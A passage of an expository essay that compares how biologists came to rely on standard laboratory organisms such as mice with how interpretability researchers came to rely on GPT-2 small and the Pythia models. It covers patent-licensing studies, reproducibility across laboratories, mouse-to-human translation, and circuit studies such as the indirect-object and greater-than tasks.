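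NIGMS could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage because there were so few applications. If the true success rate were 30 per cent, chance alone could move the observed rate for 152 applications by about seven percentage points in either direction. Success rates also leave out researchers who did not apply. If researchers believe that reviewers dislike unusual animals, those with weaker proposals may drop the idea or switch to mice, and the stronger applications that remain will do well. The figures are therefore some evidence against strong discrimination by reviewers, but they do not show that scientists feel free to choose any species.

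### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Systematic review of artificial intelligence use in behavioral analysis* (2026) examined studies that used AI to analyse the behaviour of invertebrates and larval animals. *Drosophila* appeared in 22 per cent of them, *C. elegans* in 18 per cent and zebrafish larvae in 11 per cent. Other studies examined shrimps, mostly for fish and shellfish farming, and mosquitoes, mostly because they spread disease. The three standard species remain popular even for a method that needs video more than genetic tools, though a single snapshot cannot show whether they are gaining or losing ground.

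*Do organisms need an impact factor* (Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues, 2025) tracks how papers cite organisms and other biological resources. A citation to a particular stock is better evidence of use than a species' name in an abstract. However, the method works best for organisms that already have a stock centre, so it will tend to miss researchers who collect their own animals.

In *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions* (2025), the biologist Jason Gallant argues that funding still disproportionately supports a few standard organisms and that people who study them dominate American grant panels. Gallant has worked on other species for two decades and knows the practical difficulties, but gives no counts of grants or panel members. The NIGMS figures point against his argument, at least for that institute before 2016.

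### When DuPont's mice became free to use

It is hard to tell from counts of papers and grants how much an organism's use depends on access and how much on its usefulness, because researchers build better resources for the organisms they find most useful. Economists used a dispute over patents on engineered mice to separate the two effects. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared mice that suddenly became easier to use with mice whose availability hardly changed.

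DuPont controlled patents on engineered mice of two kinds, Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can delete a gene in a single tissue, and Oncomice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. During the early 1990s DuPont required researchers to sign a licence, report their progress each year and limit how they shared mice with colleagues. It also claimed part of the revenue from any product they later developed. Few universities signed. Some scientists risked a lawsuit by exchanging mice informally. Making a new engineered mouse took at least 18 months.

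NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and one on Oncomice a year later. The agreements let academic researchers use the mice without paying DuPont once they had completed simple paperwork. The Jackson Laboratory also began distributing Cre-lox mice. It had been supplying Oncomice for several years in defiance of DuPont, so the Oncomice agreement changed access less than the Cre-lox one.

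Murray and colleagues studied papers published between 1987 and 1998 that each described a new mouse. Of these, 28 described Cre-lox mice and 102 described Oncomice. For comparison, they used 1,895 papers on knockout mice and 146 on mice with spontaneous mutations. The University of Utah had patented the knockout method too, but it never enforced the patent, so academics could use knockouts freely before and after the agreements. Murray and colleagues measured the use of each mouse by counting citations through 2006, because scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that first described it.

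Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how citations changed in the two groups. Suppose citations to a Cre-lox paper rise from 10 a year to 12 after the agreement, while citations to a knockout paper of the same age fall from 10 to 9. Without the agreement, citations to the Cre-lox paper would presumably have fallen to 9 too, so the agreement raised them by a third. Murray and colleagues made this comparison across the whole sample, adjusting for each paper's age, the calendar year and lasting differences in popularity between papers.

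The agreements increased annual citations by about 30 per cent. The effect grew from 22 per cent in the first few years to 43 per cent later, and it was larger for Cre-lox mice (47 per cent) than for Oncomice (27 per cent). To find out where the additional research came from, Murray and colleagues separated people, institutions, topics and journals that had appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse from those that had not:

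| Measured by | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keyword | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The keywords are the best evidence about topics because an indexing service assigned them, so scientists could not choose fashionable terms to make their work look original. Papers usually attract fewer new keywords as they age, because later users tend to cover similar ground. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016) shows that this decline continued for knockout papers from 1992 to 1994, while Cre-lox and Oncomouse papers of the same age gained new keywords after the agreements.

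The kind of research also changed, in line with the differences in access. For Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, citations in basic research journals rose by 120 per cent, with no change in applied journals. For Oncomice, which researchers could already order, citations in applied journals rose by 57 per cent, with no significant change in basic ones. Scientists had apparently been willing to study Oncomice but avoided applied projects in which DuPont might claim part of the proceeds.

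### How far to trust the mouse result

If Cre-lox mice and Oncomice had already been gaining on knockouts before 1998, the agreements might deserve less credit. Murray and colleagues found no significant trend of this kind, but their year-by-year estimates were imprecise. There were only 28 Cre-lox papers, so a few unusually useful mice could have influenced that group's results. The Cre-lox agreement also changed licensing and supply at the same time, so the data cannot separate the benefit of the licence from that of being able to order mice from Bar Harbor.

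If some researchers switched from knockouts to the newly available mice, this would have lowered citations in the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit, but only slightly. In an average year the Cre-lox and Oncomouse papers together received about 1,700 citations, and the knockout papers about 40,000. Even if all the extra citations had been diverted from knockouts, the comparison group would have lost only about one per cent of its citations.

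Patents might also have encouraged scientists to invent new mice, in which case weakening patents could reduce later research. The published 2016 version of *Of Mice and Academics* reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The agreements also did not seem to affect patenting by companies, according to *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2010). This is to be expected, because they covered academic research and gave companies no new rights.

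### Living libraries

Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern asked a similar question about biological resource centres, which keep cells, microbes and other living materials and send them to researchers. MIT News' *Research goes viral* calls these centres "living libraries". Like the fly and worm stock centres, they let a scientist obtain material without knowing the person who first described it. They also check their holdings, because living cultures can change, as old cultures of *E. coli* K-12 did.

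Materials in biological resource centres may attract more research because people deposit the most important ones. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, accounted for this by studying materials that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They compared citations to the associated papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved. Citations increased after the move, so the centre itself evidently made the earlier discoveries more useful.

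The two studies support each other because they concern different barriers to access. The mouse agreements removed legal restrictions, and the resource centres made materials easier to find and more reliable. In both cases, scientists built more on existing work once access to the materials improved. These findings are also good evidence for Kohler's view that free exchange helped the fly to spread, although there was no comparison group for the fly.

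### More topics, fewer species

In these natural experiments, cheaper mice brought in new people and new subjects, which seems to contradict the worry that shared resources narrow research. But Murray and colleagues counted only papers that cited one of the mice they studied, so they could not tell what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on. Some may have previously used other mice or no animals at all, and some may have given up another species.

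Access can widen while the range of species narrows, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different topic, six using mice and one each using voles, bats, songbirds and fish. Mice then become much cheaper. The vole, bat and songbird laboratories switch to mice, and two new laboratories that can now afford mice begin work on two more topics. The number of topics has risen from 10 to 12, and the number studied in mice from 6 to 11. The number of species has fallen from five to two, and the effective number from 2.5 to 1.2.

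Cost explains both changes. The American Economic Association points out that laboratories hesitate to spend a large sum on an untested idea. Cheaper mice therefore encourage speculative projects in mice. They also make other animals relatively more expensive, because anyone who wants to work on a new species must still learn to breed it and develop the basic methods.

The terms of access can add to this advantage. NIH's Cre-lox agreement allowed free use for noncommercial biomedical research but excluded higher plants and agriculture. University biologists could now use the method in mice without a fee, but the agreement did not help those who wanted to use it in maize.

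The effect of losing species depends on the research topic. If the vole laboratory was studying a process that works the same way in mice, switching may save time and give it better tools, but if mice lack that process, the laboratory has to change its question. Gallant gives the example of the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar stable through long fasts. Diabetes researchers studied it for that reason and found exendin-4, which became a treatment for type 2 diabetes. Studying mice would not have given them the lizard's version of the molecule.

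Farris and Gallant both want to make other species cheaper to study. Farris proposes that groups of researchers choose a few animals suited to their questions and develop genetic tools for them, starting with methods such as CRISPR that already work in many species. Gallant prefers shared facilities and databases that can serve any organism. The mouse results give some reason to expect that such plans would attract new researchers if they succeed, but many researchers already knew how to use DuPont's mice. A species with only a few specialists would probably need years of support before easier access had a comparable effect.

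## What comparisons between strains and species show

Biologists have tested whether results hold more widely by repeating experiments, often with mice, in other laboratories, strains, environments and species. Large differences between inbred strains usually reappear in other laboratories. The effect of a single mutation or drug is less dependable, and has sometimes reversed when researchers changed the animal's other genes or the microbes it lived with.

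### The same mice in different laboratories

Crabbe and colleagues (1999), in *Genetics of mouse behavior*, tested several inbred strains and one knockout at the same time in Albany, Portland and Edmonton. Each laboratory ran the same six tests, including measures of activity in an open box and preference for alcohol. They matched their equipment, procedures and many features of the animals' surroundings. The strains differed markedly in every test, but the laboratories still got systematically different results. In some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

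MacKay and Anholt (2007) found the overall pattern reassuring, because a later study by Wahlsten and colleagues showed that strain differences persisted across places and decades. In that study, the part of the strain effect that varied with the laboratory averaged 17 per cent of the main effects for activity and 18 per cent for alcohol preference. Variation of that size would seldom hide a large difference between two strains, but it could easily hide, or be mistaken for, the effect of one mutation, which is often much smaller.

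Laboratories can still get different results when they coordinate their methods. In *Laboratory conditions matter*, Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026) sent mouse littermates from one breeder to four laboratories, which kept some mice alone and others in groups of four. The laboratories used the same daily routine and test equipment. At one site, females kept alone spent less time than grouped females on the exposed parts of a raised maze, while at another they tended to spend more. Overall, the site affected the results more than the housing, which the researchers had set out to study.

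Other standard animals also vary between laboratories. *Convergent Geroscience* reports that lifespan differs substantially between laboratories' stocks of N2, the standard worm strain. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports that the effects of some treatments on a sawfly and the flour beetle *Tribolium* depended on the laboratory.

### Can standardization make results less reproducible?

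Textbooks recommend uniform animals and housing partly to make results easier to reproduce. In 2000 the animal behaviour researcher Hanno Würbel called this reasoning the standardization fallacy. Uniform conditions reduce variation within one laboratory, but every laboratory has its own noise, smells, microbes and staff. If a treatment works differently under different conditions, a uniform experiment gives a precise answer for only one set of conditions.

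A hypothetical drug reduces tissue damage by 50 per cent on average, but its effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each laboratory also has a sampling error of 10 points because it tests a limited number of mice. It reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that should include the true value in 95 per cent of studies, but this interval includes the drug's true average effect only about 83 per cent of the time because the calculation ignores differences between laboratories. If the laboratory halves its sampling error by using more uniform mice, the interval becomes half as wide and includes the true average only 62 per cent of the time. Dividing the animals among four laboratories would help more, because it would cut the variance due to differences between laboratories to a quarter.

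Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, tested this reasoning with published data. They took 50 studies of cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents, which together suggested that cooling reduces the area of dead brain tissue by 47.8 per cent. They treated this figure as the truth. They then simulated 100,000 experiments with 24 animals each, drawing the animals from one study or dividing them among several:

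| Laboratories | Interval included the "true" effect | Experiment missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Testing more animals in a single laboratory made the intervals narrower but less likely to include the true effect. Adding laboratories also improved accuracy for 12 other treatments. However, dividing a total of only 12 animals among three laboratories raised the chance of missing cooling's effect from 30 to 36 per cent.

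Voelkl and colleagues conclude that standardization within studies is a major cause of poor reproducibility, but their simulation does not isolate its effect, because the original studies differed in species, strain and procedure as well as location. Their results clearly varied more than chance would explain, but the results of less standardized versions might have varied just as much.

### Varying conditions on purpose

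Few researchers can recruit three other laboratories for each experiment, so Würbel and others tried to introduce variation within a single laboratory. In an early trial, varying only two factors produced almost perfect agreement among four repeated experiments. Jonker, Guenther and Engqvist (2013) questioned that trial in *Does systematic variation improve the reproducibility of animal experiments?* Later trials were much less encouraging.

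In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) compared two mouse strains in six laboratories. Each laboratory tested half its 64 mice under uniform conditions and varied the age and cage furnishings of the rest. Under uniform conditions, DBA/2 mice stretched forward to investigate a raised maze more often than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen but less often in Munich. Varying the conditions made the laboratories' results agree slightly better across 29 measures of behaviour, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for cage position.

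von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, had three people test the mice in each laboratory instead of one, without improving agreement. Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023), in *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, bought C57BL/6J mice from six breeding sites. One person carried the same equipment through six laboratories and did all the testing. Differences between laboratories accounted for 15.3 per cent of the variation on average, whether a laboratory's mice came from one site or five. The six sites belonged to only three companies, which may have raised their mice in much the same way.

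Würbel was an author of all three trials, so the disappointing results came from people who had expected the method to work. The results count against the remedy more than against the original argument. The laboratories did differ, as the argument predicts, but the researchers had not found which conditions to vary to imitate those differences.

Standardizing procedures across laboratories can still help. The insect paper cites a mouse drug study in which shared procedures substantially reduced variation between laboratories. *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* describes a planned sepsis study in which several laboratories will use the same supplier, equipment and procedures but leave differences in buildings and staff uncontrolled. Voelkl (2020) goes further and proposes deliberate variation as a general part of good experimental design.

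### The same mutation in different strains

If every laboratory used C57BL/6J mice, their results could all agree and still not hold for other strains. In 2016 Laura Sittig and colleagues checked how often this might happen with two mutations. One disables a copy of *Cacna1c*, which human studies have linked to bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The other disables a copy of *Tcf7l2*, which human studies have linked to type 2 diabetes. The team mated C57BL/6J mice carrying one of the mutations with mice from about 30 inbred strains. About half the offspring in each cross inherited the mutation. Offspring of the same cross were otherwise almost genetically identical, so each cross separately tested the mutation's effect.

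BioWorld reports that losing one copy of a gene often mattered much more in some crosses than in others, and in four cases had opposite effects. Some mice with only one working copy of *Tcf7l2*, for example, startled less at a loud noise, while others startled more. A laboratory that used a single strain could have found either effect, replicated it, and concluded that it applied to mice in general.

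With so many crosses and tests, chance alone would produce some apparent reversals, so the general pattern is better evidence than the result from any one strain. The design also left out much of the possible variation, because all the mice inherited half their chromosomes from C57BL/6J.

*Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating* gives a similar example. Mice without a working *Fmr1* gene are a common model of fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, and some of their autism-related behaviour depends on the strain. The review distinguishes such cases from a technical error. Researchers made many early knockout mice from stem cells of a strain called 129, then bred the mutation into C57BL/6. A stretch of 129 chromosome around the disabled gene usually came with it, and a gene in that stretch may cause an effect that researchers attribute to the knockout.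 Better controls can correct this error, but if a mutation really acts differently in different strains, researchers have to test several strains.

A species can also seem unsuitable for studying a disease because researchers have not tried the right strain. Many researchers believed that no mouse was a good model of MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. According to *Unlocking metabolic insights with mouse genetic diversity*, mice of the wild-derived strain PWK/PhJ develop it on a Western diet, with as much scarring as in human patients. Laboratories could easily obtain this strain, but researchers learned that it was suitable only by trying it, so it would be unfair to fault them for not starting with it.

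### Mice with ordinary germs

Suppliers keep laboratory mice free of many infections, which makes experiments more uniform but leaves the immune system with little experience. In 2016 Lalit Beura and colleagues compared the immune cells of laboratory mice with those of people and of mice from pet shops. Adult laboratory mice had few of the experienced T cells that adult humans and pet-shop mice have in tissues such as the gut, and their immune systems looked more like those of human newborns.

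Pet-shop mice also differ genetically from laboratory strains, so the team put inbred mice in cages with them. About a fifth of the inbred mice died of the infections they caught. The survivors developed immune cells much more like those of adult humans, and when the team infected them with the bacterium *Listeria*, they carried far less of it than ordinary laboratory mice did. Since the survivors' genes had not changed, the microbes must have caused these differences.

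In 2019, Stephan Rosshart and colleagues transferred C57BL/6 embryos into wild mice, which gave birth to young with the genes of the laboratory strain and the microbes of wild mice. The team used these "wildlings" to retest two treatments that had looked promising in laboratory animals but failed in people.

The first treatment was an antibody that activates T cells through a receptor called CD28. In laboratory rodents, such antibodies mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which suppress immune responses. In 2006 a company gave one of them, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers in London, and all six needed intensive care for a severe inflammatory reaction. Wildlings given a similar antibody also produced inflammatory signals, and their regulatory T cells did not multiply as those of laboratory mice did. The second treatment blocked TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation. It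 protected laboratory mice from lethal septic shock but failed in both patients and wildlings.

These results suggest that laboratory mice were poor predictors of human responses because of their living conditions, and not only because of their species. But Rosshart and colleagues already knew that both human trials had failed, and an animal in which every treatment failed would have matched those outcomes equally well. A stronger test would include treatments that worked in people and record the wildlings' results before anyone knew the human ones.

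### One set of data, two conclusions

In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues compared how gene activity in blood cells changed after burns, other serious injuries and exposure to endotoxin, a bacterial poison. They used data from patients, healthy volunteers and C57BL/6 mice. They selected nearly 5,000 genes that changed significantly in people and had a mouse counterpart. The changes were very similar across the human conditions, but the mouse changes explained less than a tenth of the variation in the human ones. Between 47 and 61 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Seok and colleagues concluded that mice mimic human inflammatory disease poorly.

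Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data in 2015 and concluded that gene responses in mice closely resemble those in human inflammatory diseases. The main difference in their method was that they used only genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 per cent of these genes changed in the same direction in mice and humans.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be correct. Out of 100 genes that change in people, 20 also change clearly in mice, 18 of them in the same direction. The other 80 barely change in mice, so random fluctuations determine their apparent direction, and about 40 match by chance. Seok's method includes all 100 genes and gives 58 matches, or 58 per cent, while Takao and Miyakawa's includes only the 20 that change clearly in both species and gives 18 matches, or 90 per cent.

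The teams also reported different statistics. Seok and colleagues gave the squared correlation, while Takao and Miyakawa gave an unsquared correlation between the genes' ranks, which ran from 0.43 to 0.68. Squaring those figures gives 0.18 to 0.46, still well above Seok's result, so the choice of genes mattered more than the choice of statistic.

A researcher who has only mouse data and wants to predict what happens in patients needs to know how many of the genes that change in mice also change in people. Neither analysis can provide that number, because both left out genes that changed only in mice. Seok's team began with the genes that changed in people, and Takao and Miyakawa needed the human data to choose theirs. Takao and Miyakawa showed that the two species share part of the response, but their percentages make the mouse look more reliable than it would be in practice.

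The data also could not separate the effect of species from the effects of other differences between the patients and the mice. The patients varied in age and genes and received intensive care, while the mice came from one inbred strain. A wider range of strains, or mice with ordinary microbes, might have matched the patients better.

In 2018 Rachelly Normand and colleagues tried to predict human results from mouse data. They trained a statistical model on earlier pairs of mouse and human data, then used it to adjust new mouse results. Where the model helped, the adjusted results overlapped 20 to 50 per cent more with the genes that changed in patients. Their model is an example of the local key that Sartori asks for.

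### How often treatments succeed in people

*Unlocking metabolic insights with mouse genetic diversity* repeats an often-quoted estimate that only a third of mouse findings hold in humans. The estimate comes from a 2006 survey by Daniel Hackam and Donald Redelmeier, who followed up 76 highly cited animal studies. Human trials had confirmed 28 and contradicted 14, and nobody had properly tested the other 34. Two thirds of the findings properly tested in humans therefore held up. Highly cited studies are also unlikely to be typical of animal research.

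Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues published a larger analysis of 367 treatments for 54 diseases in 2024. Half of the treatments reached human studies, 40 per cent reached a randomized trial and 5 per cent received regulatory approval. Yet when the team compared animal and human studies of the same treatments, positive results agreed 86 per cent of the time.

The 5 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often animals give the right answer, because half the treatments never reached people, some were still in development, and companies abandon drugs because of cost, competition or side effects as well as lack of benefit. The 86 per cent is probably too favourable, since small early trials often give positive results that larger ones do not confirm. Neither figure shows whether another species or human cells in a dish would have predicted results in people better, because nobody tested the same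 treatments in them for comparison.

### US policy since 2025

American agencies have started to move away from animal studies. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, published a plan to make these studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. The plan started with monoclonal antibodies, which often recognize a human protein but not the animal version. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting developers of many such antibodies skip six-month toxicity tests in monkeys.

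NIH announced in April 2025 that it would set up an office to develop and validate alternatives to animals. In July it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals limited to animal research. In September it committed $87 million to a centre for standard organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. None of these measures bans animal experiments, and scientists can still propose them.

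The poor record of some animal tests is a good reason to look for alternatives, but the alternatives need the same checks. Early tests on human blood cells missed the danger of the antibody TGN1412, just as tests in monkeys had. Researchers reproduced the reaction in a dish only after they fixed the antibody to a surface. Standard organoids could also represent too little genetic variation, as inbred mice did, if most of them come from a few donors.

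### What sequencing many species revealed

Experiments on mice and people test one extension of a finding at a time. Cheap DNA sequencing lets biologists compare hundreds of species, and Nery and colleagues review the results, some of which address questions that biologists could not answer by studying a single species. For example, whales, seals and manatees descend from different land mammals, so biologists can ask whether similar ways of life led to similar genetic changes. Whales and seals, which eat animals, have lost a family of taste genes that the plant-eating manatees and dugongs kept.

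Other findings corrected impressions drawn from the standard species. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome. According to Nery and colleagues, they make up about 3 per cent of the fly's genome and are largely inactive in the worm, but they make up 45 per cent of the human genome and up to 85 per cent in plants such as maize. Animals also acquire genes from distantly related organisms more often than biologists had thought. Aphids acquired pigment-making genes from fungi, and about 8 per cent of the genes of bdelloid rotifers, microscopic freshwater animals, came from bacteria, fungi and plants.

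Standard species also revealed some of these phenomena. Barbara McClintock discovered transposable elements in maize in the 1940s. The fly later provided a striking example of both transposition and transfer between species. A transposable element called P arrived from another fly species and spread through wild *D. melanogaster* during the twentieth century. Laboratory stocks founded before it spread lacked it. In the 1970s geneticists noticed that many offspring of wild males and laboratory females were sterile, and they traced the problem to P elements. They could not have found P by studying the old stocks alone, but crossing those stocks with wild flies of the same species revealed it.

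Comparisons like these can show where a rule from the fly or mouse stops applying. They are a poor guide to what biologists should have studied instead, because that depends on what was feasible at the time. Biologists in Morgan's day could not sequence a rotifer's genome, and biologists today cannot keep thousands of manatees to test what a gene does. Sequences alone also leave many functions unexplained, and Nery and colleagues note that most genetic tools still exist for only a handful of species. Sequencing has focused mostly on vertebrates and plants, leaving marine invertebrates and protists, a vast range of mostly single-celled organisms, largely unexplored.

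## How GPT-2 small and Pythia became the usual subjects of interpretability

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. These are set by training rather than by hand, so even the model's makers may not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the model's internal parts, and they have often used GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019 for other purposes, and interpretability researchers took it up because it was available, much as Tatum had used *E. coli* K-12. The research group EleutherAI and its collaborators released Pythia in 2023 specifically for research.

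### The parts of a language model

GPT-2 small and Pythia are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 heads.

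A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out one task. To test whether an attention head belongs to a circuit, researchers can replace its output with an average value and see whether the model's predictions get worse. They call this a knockout, the term mouse geneticists use for disabling a gene.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features are easier to name than neurons. For example, one may be active mainly in text about encryption.

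### A small model that anyone could download

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 small in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November because it feared misuse. Laboratories that download the same weights get identical models, whereas inbred mice still vary slightly and acquire new mutations.

GPT-2 small became popular partly because it runs on an ordinary computer and partly because it came out early. GPT-Neo 125M and OPT-125M have almost the same dimensions, and both were available by mid-2022. GPT-Neo was better documented than GPT-2, because EleutherAI had trained it on public data and released at least 30 intermediate versions of each model. But GPT-2 small was two years older, so more researchers already knew it.

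GPT-2 small and Pythia also had convenient software for interpretability research. Machine-learning software is usually designed for training models, which makes it awkward to inspect or change what happens inside a finished one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how TransformerLens, a free library started by Neel Nanda, solved this problem for GPT-2 and other models. With it, a researcher can record, remove or replace the output of any part of a model as it runs. A newcomer can test an idea without first building the tools, just as a newcomer to fly genetics could send for mutant flies.

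### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022 a team led from the AI safety organization Redwood Research used GPT-2 small for what was then the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues), examines how the model continues this opening: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names in the sentence, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left over.

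GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples. The average difference between the two names' scores was 3.56. These scores are logarithmic, so a difference of that size makes the correct name e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as the other.

To find the heads responsible, the team developed a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from a second run, in which three unrelated names replaced Mary and John. If the model became less likely to predict "Mary", that head had supplied information about the names. They could also limit the change to one route through the model, which separated a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. They started with the heads that directly affected the output, then traced the heads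 that influenced those, working backward to the names.

They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Signal at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to signal the repetition by a second route |
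| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the name mover heads are knocked out |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score for "Mary" |

The team checked these roles separately. For instance, to see whether name mover heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

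The backup heads were a surprise because they are inactive in this task until someone removes the usual name movers. A simple knockout can therefore make an important head look dispensable, just as a duplicate gene in *Xenopus* can mask the loss of the original. The negative heads are also puzzling because they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that they might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

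The explanation was incomplete. It failed the hardest tests that Wang and colleagues devised, and they did not examine what the MLPs contribute, although the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. But other researchers now had a worked example, a method, a set of test sentences and the code for the experiments.

### How each result made the next one cheaper

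Research on the second well-known circuit in GPT-2 small built directly on research on the first, the indirect-object circuit. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and looked at which two digits it predicted next. Variengien had also worked on the earlier circuit, and both studies used path patching.

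GPT-2 small assigned 81.7 percentage points more total probability to years after the start date than to other years. The team then supplied the real start date only through the circuit they had found and gave the rest of the model a misleading date ending in 01. The difference fell only to 72.7 points. When they instead gave the circuit the misleading date and the rest of the model the real one, the difference became −36.6 points, meaning the model assigned more probability to impossible dates. These tests are good evidence that the circuit is responsible for most of the model's preference for later years.

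Hanna and colleagues call GPT-2's size "ideal for low-level study". A small model takes much less computation to search. In their first search they tested 144 heads and 12 MLPs on 490 sentences, which takes about 76,000 runs of the model. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights has 1,056 heads and MLPs, so by a rough calculation the same search would need nearly seven times as many runs, each with more than fifty times as much arithmetic.

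The choice of model also limited which questions researchers could study. Because GPT-2 small is weak at mathematics, Hanna and colleagues had to design a task simple enough for it. Researchers cannot use GPT-2 small to study how a model solves long algebra problems, because it cannot solve them, just as they cannot use *C. elegans* to study how an animal regrows tissue.

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers another reason to stay with GPT-2 small, because training a good set takes time and computing power, but others can reuse it. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, a page on a public website for exploring features, lists six releases between December 2023 and July 2024. OpenAI made two, and the researcher Joseph Bloom made two. Bloom's February 2024 release covered all 12 layers, and Neuronpedia has short, automatically generated descriptions of its features.

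Researchers then began using known circuits to test new methods. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders, which use features to approximate what a model's MLPs compute. The interpretability company Goodfire trained some on GPT-2 small and tested them on the greater-than task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* explains that the team picked this task because it already had a "well-characterized circuit" that depends heavily on MLPs.

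They found features that promoted larger numbers, as expected. But the most influential one promoted high years almost regardless of the start date, so it could promote 62 even after 90. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied had responded to the start date much more clearly. Without that earlier study, this oddity would have been harder to notice. A well-studied task is therefore a sensible place to try a new method, but researchers who always choose one will keep examining the same few tasks.

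By 2026 a small team could do a study almost entirely with models and tools that other people had built. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small, which they loaded through TransformerLens. They applied Bloom's autoencoder for one layer and looked up the features on Neuronpedia. Running 300 sentences on a laptop took about ten minutes.

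Of the 24,576 features Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined, the one most strongly associated with mistakes was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong. Removing the feature made the model do slightly worse on these sentences, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that it confused door keys with encryption keys. In four of five repetitions with new sentences, a different feature was most strongly associated with mistakes. The explanation based on the original feature therefore did not hold up, although the effect of the word "keys" was robust. Shared resources had made it easy to both produce and check this plausible but mistaken explanation.

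Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results also show that two studies of the same model and task may not be comparable, because they can measure success differently. They report 79.7 per cent accuracy and describe it as within the range that Wang and colleagues found, although the earlier figure was 99.3 per cent. Wang's team checked only whether "Mary" was more probable than "John". The later study required "Mary" to be the model's first word, so an answer beginning with "the" would count as a failure.

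### Pythia, a family designed for research

OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small and never published its training text, so researchers could study what the model does but could say little about how it learned to do it. To fill this gap, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

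Every model trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order. The team saved 154 versions of each model, called checkpoints: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps. The 16 models have 2,464 checkpoints in total, and researchers can look up exactly which text a model had processed by each one.

Biderman and colleagues cared more about consistency than performance. They used the same basic design and the same amount of text per step at every size, even where they expected this to hurt the smaller models. They also made one technical choice because earlier work suggested it made interpretability easier. Bridges had similar priorities when he rebuilt the fly's chromosomes, but he had to remove variation from an existing animal, whereas the Pythia team could design their models from scratch.

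The Pythia team demonstrated the models by using them to study three questions about training. The first was whether a passage's position in the training data affects how likely a model is to memorize it. The team knew the order of the data, so they could check, and they found that position made no difference. Memorized passages were scattered as if at random, so a developer could not protect private text by moving it to another part of the training data.

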